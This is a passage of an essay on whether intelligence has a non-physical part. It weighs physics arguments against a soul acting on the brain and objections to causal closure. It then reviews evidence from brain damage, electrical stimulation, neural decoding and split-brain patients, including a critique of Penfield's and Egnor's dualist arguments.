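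If this framework is right, a non-physical mind could act only if the known fields behaved in unexpected ways or if an unknown field existed. Unexpected behaviour would come from extra terms in the equations, which physicists expect to shrink as the energy falls below the cutoff. At 10² electron volts, a term that shrinks in proportion to energy would have an effect of roughly one part in a billion.

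Carroll uses a relation called crossing symmetry to rule out an unknown field. If an undiscovered particle X could affect the electrons in a brain, then a collision between an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, should sometimes produce an X and an anti-X. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looked for such particles indirectly by studying the decay of the Z boson. Each extra kind of light particle that a Z boson can turn into makes it decay faster. The measured rate corresponds to 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino, and the Core Theory has three.

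This excludes any undiscovered particle with a mass below about 4 × 10¹⁰ electron volts that interacts with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact too rarely to move neurons. About 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with an atom in the body. Heavier particles might exist, but if they were common enough to affect a brain, astronomers would have noticed their mass.

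A very weak field could still add up to a noticeable force over a distance, as gravity does. Experimenters have looked for such a force by measuring the attraction between objects made of different materials. At distances above a tenth of a millimetre, any new force must be weaker than gravity, which is negligible between objects the size of a brain. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity and still be only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

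These results are strong evidence against a soul made of some subtle field or energy that physicists have overlooked. They also count against strong emergence. In the Core Theory, what an electron does depends only on the fields at its own location, so it follows the same equations in a rock as in a brain. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, Carroll considers whether the theory might break down in a brain because it contains so many particles, about 10²⁷. But by the standards of particle physics, the particles are spread so thinly that the brain is practically empty space.

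### The probabilities a mind would have to change

Quantum theory leaves individual outcomes to chance but fixes their probabilities. Each possible outcome *a* of a measurement has a number ψ_a, its amplitude, and the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, converts it into a probability:

> p(a) = |ψ_a|²

Nothing about anyone's thoughts appears in the formula. If a mind is to change how often an outcome occurs, nature must follow a different rule, which Carroll writes as

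> p(a) = f(ψ_a, M_a)

Here M_a is some mental feature of the situation and *f* is an unknown function.

Suppose again that the mathematician's intention raises a synapse's chance of releasing a packet of transmitter from 0.3 to 0.33, and that the release depends on a single quantum event. M_a would then stand for her intention, and the probability of no release would have to fall from 0.7 to 0.67, because the two probabilities must still add up to one. The increase that Beck and Eccles assumed in their model of the synapse would need a rule of this kind.

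Carroll accepts that such a rule might affect chemical reactions in a brain and never show up in experiments on equipment that is not conscious. But he calls it "a wild modification of conventional physics, not merely a loophole within it", and says anyone who seriously proposes it should say what M_a is, how it changes over time and what the function *f* is. He asks the same of anyone who suggests that a mind could change the masses or charges of particles, which he notes would also seem to violate conservation of energy and momentum. No dualist theory of intelligence has yet supplied such equations and passed a test of them.

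### The lack of tests inside conscious beings

Carroll's argument assumes from the start that the world is physical, and he says that if it is not, "all bets are off". He also acknowledges that particle physicists study collisions between a few particles at a time, so their data do not exclude a law that takes effect only in complex arrangements of matter. For example, he imagines a force that electrons, protons and neutrons produce when they form a human brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this possibility carefully.

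Pitts's reply to the energy argument therefore applies here too. Interactionists expect souls to act in brains, so they wouldn't expect a collider to detect them. The physicist Don Page has likewise stressed that nobody has tested the known laws directly inside conscious beings. Adrian Kent, a quantum physicist at Cambridge, has explored what new laws tied to consciousness might look like. He has suggested that conscious observers might depart very slightly from standard quantum theory, and that experimenters should test for this.

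These physicists are right that the tests are missing. But scientists have never tested the laws of physics in most of the places where they rely on them, and they have good reason to expect the same laws to hold there. People once expected to find exceptions in living things generally, and physiologists found none. A dualist now has to place the exception in the brain, the organ where it is hardest to check. That makes a new law improbable but not impossible, and someone with a strong independent argument for an immaterial intellect could reasonably think it more likely than Carroll does.

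### Gaps in the closure premise

Some philosophers object to the logic of the causal argument rather than the evidence for it. Closure is usually stated as the claim that every physical effect with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. David Yates argues in *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics* that this claim is too weak to support physicalism. He describes a case that satisfies it even though something non-physical helps cause the effect.

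Suppose a certain brain state P always produces a non-physical property F, because of a law of nature that is not a law of physics. P and F together move the mathematician's hand, which P could not have moved without F. Since P was enough to produce F, and the two together were enough to produce the movement, P counts as a sufficient cause of the movement. Closure therefore holds even though F made a difference. Lowe, in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, similarly argues that some forms of dualism are compatible with the strongest closure principles that anyone can plausibly defend.

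To fix this, Yates proposes a stronger premise, that the physical cause must be complete, meaning that its physical properties supply all the causal powers the effect requires. This premise excludes F but needs more evidence. Yates argues that where scientists can explain a property fully in physical terms, the evidence for the stronger premise already shows that the property is physical, so the causal argument adds nothing. For example, if neuroscientists could account for every step of the mathematician's reasoning, neuron by neuron, they could conclude that neurons did the reasoning without using Papineau's premises.

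Carroll's argument, if it works, supports the stronger premise. He claims that the equations of the Core Theory are enough to predict what the particles in a brain will do, or how probable each outcome is. If F moved the hand in a way that P alone could not, the particles would not behave as the equations predict. Yates's example therefore shows a flaw in the wording of the causal argument, but the evidence from physics would still count against F having this effect.

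Tiehen objects that even a complete list of the physical facts and laws would not entail closure. In Tiehen's example, a billiard ball is rolling towards a pocket. A non-physical substance, ectoplasm, is about to stop it, but another, prevectoplasm, blocks the ectoplasm first. The ball drops into the pocket exactly as it would have if neither substance existed, and no energy appears or disappears. Yet the prevectoplasm is a cause of what happened, because without it the ectoplasm would have stopped the ball, a pattern philosophers call double prevention.

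Gibb has built a dualist theory of the mind on the same idea. She argues that Papineau overlooked a way for something non-physical to matter. He assumed that it would have to change the amount of energy or momentum in a system or redistribute them, but a mental event might only prevent something else from interfering with a bodily movement. In her view, the mental event enables physical events to cause the movement and does not cause it itself.

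Double prevention shows that the conservation laws do not logically entail closure, but it gives much less support to the view that a soul contributes to intelligence. In Tiehen's example, the ball follows the path that the physical forces would have given it anyway. Similarly, if the soul only blocked some other non-physical influence, the neurons would still have to find the lemma, and an identical brain with neither influence would find it too.

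Tiehen also questions the evidence for closure. Many philosophers of physics think that fundamental physics contains no causes at all. Its basic equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and they connect the whole state of a region at one time to its state at another, without picking out a single event as the cause. If these philosophers are right, fundamental physics provides no examples of physical events causing one another, and defenders of closure lose much of their evidence. Tiehen allows that the defenders may find an answer, but suggests they might do better to argue that physicalism is the simpler theory.

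Physicalists can also avoid the dispute about causation by claiming instead that the physical state of a brain and its surroundings, together with the laws of physics, fixes the probability of everything the brain does next. This version of the premise is closer to what an experimenter could test.

### What would count as a violation

Even a very precise measurement of the whole brain's energy would not settle the question. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so accounting for its energy to within one per cent would leave an uncertainty of 0.2 watts, or more than 10¹⁸ electron volts per second. An ion channel needs well under a hundred electron volts to open, so a soul could open an enormous number of them every second without being detected. Cucu and Pitts also doubt that energy is the right thing to measure, because researchers would have to calculate it from other quantities. They recommend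 examining whether the known workings of the brain leave a soul enough room to act.

Cucu believes there is probably a conspicuous gap in the chain of physical causes behind voluntary action, which an immaterial mind might fill. To show that physics itself had failed, neuroscientists would have to know the physical conditions in the brain well enough to say what should have happened. They fail to explain many events simply because they have not recorded enough neurons, so an unexplained event would not be enough.

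The Core Theory is local, which makes it easier to test in the brain. The rest of the brain can affect a synapse only through what reaches it, such as ions, molecules and electric fields, so an experimenter would have to measure only a small region and everything crossing its boundary, rather than the entire brain.

It would be a violation if the probability of release changed with the person's thoughts while those local conditions stayed the same. Other laboratories would have to repeat the result, and theorists would have to rule out an unmeasured physical influence. If the size of the effect depended consistently on the content of the thought, that relation would be the beginning of the function *f* that Carroll asks for.

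A negative result would set an upper limit on any effect at that synapse, but a dualist could reply that the soul acts somewhere else or more weakly. Each negative result would still leave less room for such an effect, particularly if the tests covered the brain areas used for planning and language. Present instruments cannot measure a synapse this completely in an awake, thinking person.

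## How thinking changes when the brain is damaged, drugged or stimulated

Doctors can look for a non-physical part of thinking by observing how someone's thinking changes when part of the brain dies, when a drug suppresses it or when a surgeon passes a current through it. This method is coarser than measuring single synapses.

Changes to the brain change thinking in specific ways. For example, one injury prevents a person from forming new memories, and another takes away the ability to do arithmetic. In the argument from dependence, the simplest explanation is that the brain does the thinking. Princess Elisabeth's puzzle about vapours was an early version of this argument.

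### Producing thought or transmitting it

The best-known rival explanation comes from the American psychologist and philosopher William James. In *Human Immortality* (1898), he accepted the formula "Thought is a function of the brain" and asked what kind of function it was. He suggested that the brain might transmit a consciousness that already exists outside it, rather than produce consciousness as a kettle produces steam. He compared this to a prism, which bends and sorts light that comes from elsewhere, and to the keys of an organ, which only let air into one pipe or another. When the brain died, that stream of thought would vanish from this world, but its source would survive.

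He did not think observation could rule this out. Scientists observe only that brain and mind change together, and he regarded both production and transmission as hypotheses added to that fact. Since nobody could explain how a brain would do either, he called the two theories "exactly on a par" for the purposes of debate.

People who argue today that intelligence has a non-physical part often compare the brain to a radio. Breaking a radio does not alter the programme in the studio. If the brain were a receiver like this, damage to it should block the expression of thoughts but leave the thoughts intact.

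A stroke in the brainstem can leave someone awake and able to think but unable to move anything except the eyes, a condition called locked-in syndrome. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in this state by blinking one eyelid. Physicalists explain such cases easily, because the stroke cuts the route from the cortex to the muscles and spares the cortex. If the brain only receives thoughts from a non-physical mind, as the radio theory holds, damage to the cortex should produce something similar. A patient who could no longer do sums but could still talk should be able to report that the sums were clear in his mind but he could not express them.

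### Cases in which the thinking itself changes

In 1953 the American surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both medial temporal lobes, on the inner side of the brain, from Henry Molaison, a man with severe epilepsy who became famous as H.M. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, he could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds but could no longer turn it into a lasting memory. He did not recognise the hospital staff and could not find his way to the bathroom. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* adds that he kept his personality and general knowledge and could still learn new motor skills.

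H.M. could talk, so if his mind had remembered meeting his doctor, he could have said so. The memory seems to have been missing, rather than present but impossible to express. But a dualist can accept that memory is physical more easily than any other part of the mind. Descartes thought he could explain memory mechanically, and Aquinas held that the memory of particular events depends on a bodily organ. H.M.'s reasoning also survived. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at the age of 44 and 112 in his early seventies. His case is therefore evidence against a soul that stores its own memories, but not against an immaterial intellect.

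Arithmetic is a better test because almost everyone agrees that it belongs to the intellect. *A Specific Deficit for Numbers in a Case of Dense Acalculia* (Cipolotti, Butterworth and Denes, 1991) describes an Italian woman who had kept the accounts of her family's hotel. After a stroke in the left side of her brain, which affected the parietal lobe, she could not deal with any number above four. This was true whether the researchers used digits, spoken words or dots, and whether she answered by speaking or pointing. Her language and her reasoning about other matters remained good.

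If the stroke had only blocked the expression of numbers, one of these routes should have worked better than the others. Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke (1997), in *Arithmetic Facts without Meaning*, described a patient with a tumour in the left parietal lobe who could still recite multiplication facts but no longer understood the operations. The patient therefore could not work out answers that were not already memorised. Surgeons can also stop a patient from doing arithmetic by stimulating the left parietal lobe, and the ability returns when the current stops.

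Frontotemporal dementia, which often begins by destroying tissue in the frontal lobes, can alter moral judgement while patients still speak fluently. In *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2005), Mario Mendez and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Patients with frontotemporal dementia were much more willing to do so than healthy people or patients with Alzheimer's disease, although they still knew the ordinary moral rules. Some philosophers would defend their answer, but the disease had still changed their judgement.

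After a stroke in the right side of the brain, some patients with a paralysed left arm do not know it is paralysed and insist that it works, a condition called anosognosia. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran offered such patients a choice between a one-handed task and a two-handed task with a bigger reward. They kept choosing the two-handed task and failing at it. If the stroke had damaged only the body and left the mind intact, the patients should have noticed the problem, as a driver soon notices when the steering fails.

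Ramachandran ran cold water into the left ear of a patient who denied that her arm was paralysed. This stimulates the balance organs and, through them, the brain. For a while she admitted the paralysis and said it had lasted for days, but when the effect wore off, she denied it again. Some part of her had apparently registered the paralysis while she was denying it. That gives the transmission theory some support, but the information could just as well have been in her brain, and it took a physical stimulus to make her aware of it.

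General anaesthetics such as propofol, which strengthens the signals by which neurons inhibit one another, appear to stop thought. Patients usually wake with no memory of thinking during the operation, but this is weak evidence that they did not think, because they may have forgotten it. Robert Sanders and colleagues (2017) asked 260 anaesthetised patients to squeeze a hand, using a cuff to keep muscle-relaxing drugs out of one forearm so that the hand could still move. About 5 per cent responded, and most of those who did remembered nothing about it afterwards.

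Lighter doses are more informative because they change which conclusions a person reaches. Someone who is drunk or mildly sedated can still talk, but makes reasoning mistakes that seem correct to them at the time. If the brain were a receiver that had only lost part of its signal, the drug would cause gaps rather than confident errors.

### How far these cases should move someone's opinion

A likelihood comparison makes the inference explicit. Let *E* be the finding that brain damage sometimes changes or removes the thinking itself in people who can still communicate. Then:

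> new odds = old odds × P(*E* | the brain does the thinking) / P(*E* | the brain is a radio)

Suppose, for illustration, that *E* has a probability of 0.9 if the brain does the thinking and 0.1 if it is a radio. Observing *E* then multiplies the odds that the brain does the thinking by nine. Someone who began at nine to one in favour of the radio would end up undecided, and someone who began undecided would end at nine to one against it. Multiplying by nine again for each case would overstate the evidence, because a radio theory that could explain one case could probably explain several.

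James's own comparisons explain altered thought better than the radio does. Coloured glass changes the light passing through it, so damaging the glass changes what appears on the other side. If transmission through a damaged brain altered thought just as production by a damaged brain would, *E* would be equally probable on both theories and favour neither. But the coloured-glass theory gave no reason to expect this beforehand, and would have fitted equally well if patients' thoughts had stayed intact. Someone who therefore gave *E* a probability of 0.5 on that theory would multiply the odds by 1.8 instead of nine.

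### What a transmission theorist can still reply

A defender of transmission can therefore accept every case above, but must then also accept that the brain supplies most of the content of thought, as a stained-glass window supplies the shapes in the light that passes through it. If the state of the brain determines whether a person grasps multiplication or believes that a paralysed arm is healthy, then whatever the brain transmits may explain why the person is conscious, but it does not explain that understanding or that belief.

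Many philosophers still agree with James that the two theories are equally mysterious as accounts of consciousness, which was his subject. The claim no longer holds for arithmetic, because engineers can explain in complete detail how a physical device adds two numbers. James also thought the transmission theory better explained apparitions and mediums, and reports of thinking without a working brain would support that theory if they were confirmed.

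Aquinas had a different reply. In the *Summa Theologiae* he noted that injury to the organs of imagination or memory, as in frenzy and lethargy, stops people from understanding even what they already know. He thought the intellect has no organ of its own but needs images from the bodily senses and imagination, so damage to those can leave it without the images it needs to understand.

This explains general confusion better than the loss of one subject. The Italian woman could see the dots and hear the number words, and her intellect worked well on other topics, so the body would have to supply something specific to numbers above four. Delazer and Benke's patient knew the words but lacked the concepts. A follower of Aquinas can always say that the brain failed to supply some further ingredient, but each such ingredient attributes another part of understanding to the brain.

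### Penfield's argument and its revival

Wilder Penfield drew the opposite conclusion from his own operations and became a dualist. He operated on epilepsy patients in Montreal while they were awake, touching the cortex with an electrode to find areas he should not remove. Mind Matters' *Why Pioneer Neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield Said the Mind Is More* gives his reasons. Stimulation could move an arm or bring on a tingling, a flash of light or a memory, but neither stimulation nor seizures ever produced abstract reasoning. When his electrode moved a patient's arm, the patient always knew that the surgeon had done it, so Penfield concluded that he could not stimulate the will.

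The American neurosurgeon Michael Egnor has made this argument popular again. In Mind Matters' *Brain vs. Mind* (2025), he writes that seizures never make people do arithmetic, logic or philosophy, and infers that the brain does not generate abstract thought. He accepts that abstract thought ordinarily requires brain activity, since alcohol or a blow to the head disrupts it, but denies that brain activity is enough. Most of the evidence from damage is therefore compatible with his view, and his case depends on seizures and electrodes not producing abstract thought.

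In *How a Neurosurgeon Showed That Abstract Thought Is Immaterial*, Egnor (2025) estimates 1.1 million failures by multiplying Penfield's 1,100 awake operations by about eight hours each and two stimulations a minute. This assumes that Penfield stimulated the brain throughout each operation, with no time for opening the skull or removing tissue. Elsewhere Egnor gives a figure in the hundreds of thousands, which is more plausible and still large.

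Egnor's figure of 55,000 evoked memories, with not one abstract thought among them, is much further off. It rests on a critic's statement that Penfield could evoke complex memories in only about 5 per cent of cases. That percentage makes sense only as a share of patients, but Egnor takes it as a share of stimulations. Penfield and his colleague Phanor Perot reported in 1963 that 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes they had stimulated relived experiences of this kind. Even with several responses from each patient, the number of evoked memories would be in the hundreds at most. The absence of abstract thoughts among so few memories is much less surprising.

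### Do seizures ever contain thoughts?

Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper introduced the term "forced thinking" for a rare kind of seizure in which a thought intrudes on the patient. The International League Against Epilepsy's *Cognitive Seizure* lists forced thought among the changes that can mark the start of a focal seizure, which begins in a particular part of the brain. *Forced thinking about hypercognitive seizures* (Greenfield and Synowiec, 2017) notes that researchers disagree about where in the brain forced thinking arises.

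Egnor (2019), in *A Materialist Neuroscientist Continues the Argument with Himself*, discusses a woman whose seizures consisted of the thought "I have something that I must do". The psychiatrist Faizal Ali had offered her as an example of an intellectual seizure. Egnor replied that forced thinking always has concrete or emotional content and so is not abstract. He also pointed out an inconsistency, since Ali went on to explain why intellectual seizures do not occur. The two statements are consistent only if Ali meant that seizures can contain a simple thought but not a chain of reasoning.

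The reply about concrete content depends on where one draws the line between concrete and abstract thoughts. Mind Matters uses the term "abstract" broadly, giving "dogs are better than cats" and "snow is great for skiing" as examples of abstract thoughts that seizures never evoke. If those are abstract, an unspecified obligation to do something seems abstract too.

Calculation can also set off a seizure. In reflex epilepsy, a particular stimulus or activity reliably triggers seizures. Flashing lights are the most common trigger, but Hanif and Musick (2021), in *Reflex Epilepsy*, also list thinking and reading, and they suggest that decision-making contributes to some seizures during video games. *Electroencephalography in the Diagnosis of Genetic Generalized Epilepsy Syndromes* describes a study of patients whose triggers were calculation, spatial tasks, and card or board games, 96 per cent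 of whom had had generalised convulsions.

Hanif and Musick explain that a reflex seizure starts where a normally functioning brain network overlaps with overly excitable cortex. On their account, doing a sum activates particular tissue strongly enough to cause a seizure. This shows that the brain is active during arithmetic, which Egnor accepts, but not that brain activity is sufficient for arithmetic, because here the thought comes before the seizure.

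### Electrodes that evoke thoughts and intentions

More direct evidence comes from studies in which electrical current produces thoughts. *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* (Popa, Donos and colleagues, 2016) describes 52 patients in Bucharest who had electrodes deep in the brain to locate the source of their epilepsy. The researchers passed small currents between neighbouring contacts for five seconds at a time and asked the patients what they noticed. Three patients had intrusive thoughts when the current reached the prefrontal cortex or the fibres beneath it.

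| Patient | Current | What the patient reported |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 35 | 1.25 mA, then 3 mA | The word in her mind vanished and something else replaced it; at the higher current, it was "the idea of leaving" |
| Man, 28 | 0.25 mA, then up to 3 mA | A thought that seemed to come from nowhere; later, one that might embarrass him if he said it aloud |
| Man, 29 | 1.25 mA | Someone seemed to erase his thoughts and put others in their place |

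The thoughts also interrupted what the patients were doing, such as counting to 100 or listing words. Popa and colleagues distinguish these thoughts from hearing a voice. They found no emotional involvement, whereas Mind Matters describes forced thinking as coming with strong emotions. In the woman's case, recordings showed no seizure activity that could have caused the thought.

However, only three of the 52 patients reported such thoughts, and two of them could not say what a thought had been about even when they were sure they had had one. The study is good evidence that a current can put a thought into someone's mind, but it contains no example of a current producing an inference.

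Penfield's claim about the will has held up less well. The French neuroscientist Michel Desmurget and his colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex made patients strongly want and intend to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left side of the brain made them want to move their lips or talk. When the researchers increased the current, patients believed they had actually moved, although electrodes on their muscles recorded no activity. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having done so.

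Yong's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* reports that Desmurget's patients used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting. One said he had felt a desire to lick his lips. The urges that Itzhak Fried had evoked in 1991 by stimulating the supplementary motor area were different, because they felt irresistible and foreign to the patient. Penfield's patients could always tell the movements the surgeon caused from their own, whereas Desmurget's patients experienced the effect of the surgeon's current as their own wish, or did not notice a movement that it caused.

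A dualist can answer that wanting to lick one's lips is an appetite, and that the will is the power to decide whether to act on it. This distinction is reasonable. None of the seven patients acted on an evoked wish, and the study does not show that stimulation can make someone reach a considered decision. But the distinction defines the will more narrowly than Penfield did when he said his stimulation had not reached it, because he had relied on patients' sense of whether a movement was theirs.

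Scientific American's *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience*, by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, includes a case closer to deliberation. Stimulation led a patient to describe heading towards a storm, with a hill in the way, and asking "How am I going to get over that, through that?" Koch's list of experiences that electrodes have evoked includes a will to persevere against an unidentified challenge.

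Penfield and Egnor are still right that in about a century and a half of stimulating the human brain, no surgeon has reported causing a patient to work through a proof, or even a sum.

### Why a single electrode would not be expected to evoke a proof

The largest systematic study of the question, *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020), partly confirms Penfield's observation. It covers ten years of results from 1,537 sites in 67 patients at Stanford. After each stimulation, a neurologist asked whether the patient had noticed anything. Patients reported an effect in 11 of 116 sham stimulations, which delivered no current. The researchers discarded those reports and sorted the sites by brain network.

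| Network | Sites at which stimulation had an effect |
|---|---|
| Movement and touch | 55% |
| Vision | 52% |
| Frontoparietal (attention and control) | 32% |
| Default (memory, mind-wandering and other inward thought) | 21% |

The effects of stimulation included movements, visual distortions, smells, emotions and memories. The researchers sorted them into eight categories, none of which was for abstract thought. Brain networks that deal with abstract matters responded least often, even though the sites that didn't respond received more current on average than the responsive sites had needed.

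Egnor thinks that stimulating these networks has no effect because abstract thought has a non-physical source. But Fox and colleagues found that stimulation also had no effect at 48 per cent of the sites in the visual network, and no one takes this as evidence that vision is partly non-physical. A brain area's failure to respond to an electrode is therefore weak evidence about what that area does.

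The arrangement of neurons may explain why the rates differ. In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, so a current that excites all of them at once produces a fairly consistent signal, such as one for a flash in one part of the visual field. In the regions used for planning and abstract thought, neighbouring neurons respond to different mixtures of things, so a current there excites neurons with unrelated roles. Fox and colleagues say such a current directly affects about 500,000 cells. These regions also have many long-distance connections, and the current's effect may quickly weaken as it spreads through them.

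Ali compared the brain to an orchestra, in which one player can produce a note but a symphony requires the sections to coordinate. Discover's *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead* makes the same point about hammering on one key of a piano. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a thought required a particular pattern of activity across only 100 small groups of neurons, each either on or off. There would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns, so a million random attempts would have almost no chance of finding the right one. An electrode cannot even try patterns at random, because it switches on whole neighbourhoods of neurons together.

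Surgeons have had this difficulty even with letters, which are much simpler than a proof. Scientific American describes attempts to make people see letters by stimulating the visual cortex. One electrode produces a spot of light, but in one participant, five electrodes used together produced two large spots and no recognisable shape. When the researchers activated electrodes one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm, the participant could recognise a Z, N, V or W. Recognition depended on the right pattern of stimulation over time, which Penfield's probe could not produce.

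Egnor answers this in Mind Matters' *Why Egnor Finds Neuroscientists' Lack of Curiosity "Unbelievable"* (2026). He says that "one plus one is two" is a simple thought that many five-year-olds can have, whereas a single stimulation could bring back a detailed conversation from decades ago. He asks why a crude current that can evoke such a complex memory can never evoke such a simple thought.

A thought that is short to write down may still need a complicated pattern of brain activity. Memory is also a poor comparison, because the brain has stored the parts of a memory together, and activity in some of them spreads to the rest. This is how a smell or a few notes of a song can bring back a whole scene, and a current in the right place could do the same. A new proof has no stored pattern to complete, so nothing could trigger it in this way.

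This explains the absence of evoked proofs better than the absence of evoked sums. Most adults have memorised that one plus one is two, so a current should sometimes bring it to mind. Perhaps it has, and no one noticed. A patient on an operating table would remark on a vivid scene from childhood, but might mistake an evoked thought about a sum for his own. Fox and colleagues consider this possibility for the inward-looking networks, but doubt that it explains much of the lack of reported effects, because their patients were good at telling real stimulation from sham. If physicalism is true, surgeons with enough finely controlled electrodes should eventually evoke a memorised sum. Continued failure with such equipment would support Egnor's position more strongly than any result from Penfield's probe could.

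### Recording arithmetic and inner speech

An electrode can record a pattern of brain activity more easily than it can create one by stimulation. The piece in Discover describes an early example of recording, in which volunteers privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen. From brain scans taken during the delay, the researchers could predict the choice more often than chance, though far from perfectly. The information was in the pattern across a wide area of the prefrontal cortex rather than at any single point, as one would expect if Penfield was stimulating too small a region at a time.

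Esther Kutter and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal Codes for Arithmetic Rule Processing in the Human Brain*, recorded from individual neurons while nine patients with epilepsy did simple additions and subtractions. The patients already had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe. Some neurons fired more during addition and others during subtraction, whether the instruction was a symbol or a word, so they were not merely responding to the look of a plus sign. A computer program could identify the operation from their activity with accuracy well above chance. In the hippocampus, the same neurons kept signalling the operation while the patient calculated, whereas in the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex the signal passed rapidly from one set of neurons to another.

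This finding is awkward for anyone who thinks that the brain supplies only images and sensations for an immaterial intellect to interpret, because addition is not an image and the neurons tracked it across different notations. Kutter and colleagues did not show that these neurons carry out the addition, so a dualist could say that the intellect applies the rule and the neurons only register that it has done so. But on that account the brain still registers abstract rules, and the intellect must keep acting on neurons to make this happen.

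Other researchers have decoded the words that people say silently to themselves. In *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked with four people severely paralysed by motor neurone disease or a stroke. Each had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls the muscles of speech. As the participants imagined saying sentences, without trying to speak, a program turned their brain activity into text. It got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26 and 54 per cent with a vocabulary of 125,000.

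The program also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When they counted coloured shapes on a screen, it could detect traces of the number words. People can think without words and can recite words without thinking, so inner speech is not the same as thought. Kunz and colleagues decoded the imagined sound of the counting, not the understanding of number behind it.

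Recordings of either kind show only that brain and mind change together, which James called concomitant variation. To show that the neurons do the arithmetic, a researcher would have to impose the neural pattern for subtraction while someone was trying to add, and see whether the person gave the answer to the subtraction and believed it was right. Surgeons cannot yet do this. Scientific American notes that a piece of brain the size of a quinoa seed contains 50,000 or more neurons, and nobody can pick out the ones that take part in a given thought and stimulate only those.

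## Cases said to show thinking without a working brain

One confirmed case of a person reasoning while the brain was inactive would support the non-physical view more than any argument about what electrodes fail to evoke. In *The Immortal Mind* (2025), Egnor, the neurosurgeon who revived Penfield's argument, and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary argue that medicine already offers cases pointing this way. They cite patients with divided or missing brain tissue, people revived after their hearts stopped, and people with dementia who suddenly become lucid. The neurologist Steven Novella has accused them of cherry-picking.

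Their theory follows Aquinas. In *A Science-Based Case for the Immortality of the Human Soul*, an article for the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, O'Leary assigns movement, sensation, memory and emotion to the brain, and only abstract thought and moral choice to the immaterial part of the mind. A case therefore supports the theory only if it involves abstract thought or moral choice that the brain could not have produced. Several of their cases instead involve seeing, remembering or feeling.

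### Split brains

The corpus callosum, a band of about 200 million nerve fibres, joins the two halves of the cerebral cortex. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Patients usually seem normal afterwards and feel like one person.

Each half of the brain sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually produces speech. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected, and found that those who denied seeing a word flashed on the left could still pick out the matching object with the left hand. The silent right half could even find an object from a description such as "a measuring instrument". In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) concluded that each half had its own perceptions, memories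 and ideas, largely cut off from the other's.

Egnor thinks that the surgery divides perception but not abstract thought. His main evidence is work from the 1980s by Alice Cronin-Golomb, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his example in Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist* (2025), one half of the brain sees a violin and the other an artist's palette, and the patient links them as forms of art although no part of the brain has seen both. Egnor calculates that cutting the callosum removes 99.99925 per cent of the connections between the halves and leaves about 1,500 fibres deeper in the brain. He cites an estimate that these carry no more than one bit per second.

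But a broad concept takes very little information to convey. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, and three bits can pick out one of eight categories. A channel far too narrow for the hidden picture itself could still carry a hint that the picture has something to do with art. Sperry had already described such hints. He found that specific information stayed in one half of the brain, but emotional tone and shades of meaning crossed over, apparently through the brainstem, and helped the speaking half guess what the other had seen.

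Egnor replies in Mind Matters (2024) that a detour through the deeper pathways would take hundreds of milliseconds, and that response times showed no such delay. Other experiments did find a delay. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, describe two patients who could say which of two numbers had appeared on the left, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than for numbers on the right. One of them could also name any number from 2 to 9, taking longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until a number "stood out".

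Volz and colleagues also describe a patient who seemed to combine concepts. When one half of his brain saw "bow" and the other "arrow", his left hand drew a bow and arrow. When the words were "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire with a dog on top, never a hot dog. Apparently, each half had used the same hand to draw what it had read. If a single intellect had grasped both words, it should have recognized the phrase easily.

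It is still unclear whether these patients have one consciousness or two. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could not compare pictures across the midline but could report where a stimulus was, and often what it was, with either hand or in words. They concluded that the surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. Volz and colleagues replied that the halves of the brain might be cueing each other with tiny movements of the eyes or face, or that one half might be controlling both hands.

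Members of both camps then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that the evidence could not settle how many conscious agents a split-brain patient has. They disagreed about why some functions stay unified, but each explanation they considered was physical: connections deeper in the brain, control of an arm by the half of the brain on the same side, and cueing.

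*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct comparison between three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole callosum and one, BT, who had kept about a centimetre of it at the back. In one task, an experimenter touched one of the blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient indicated the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other.

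| Patient | Callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
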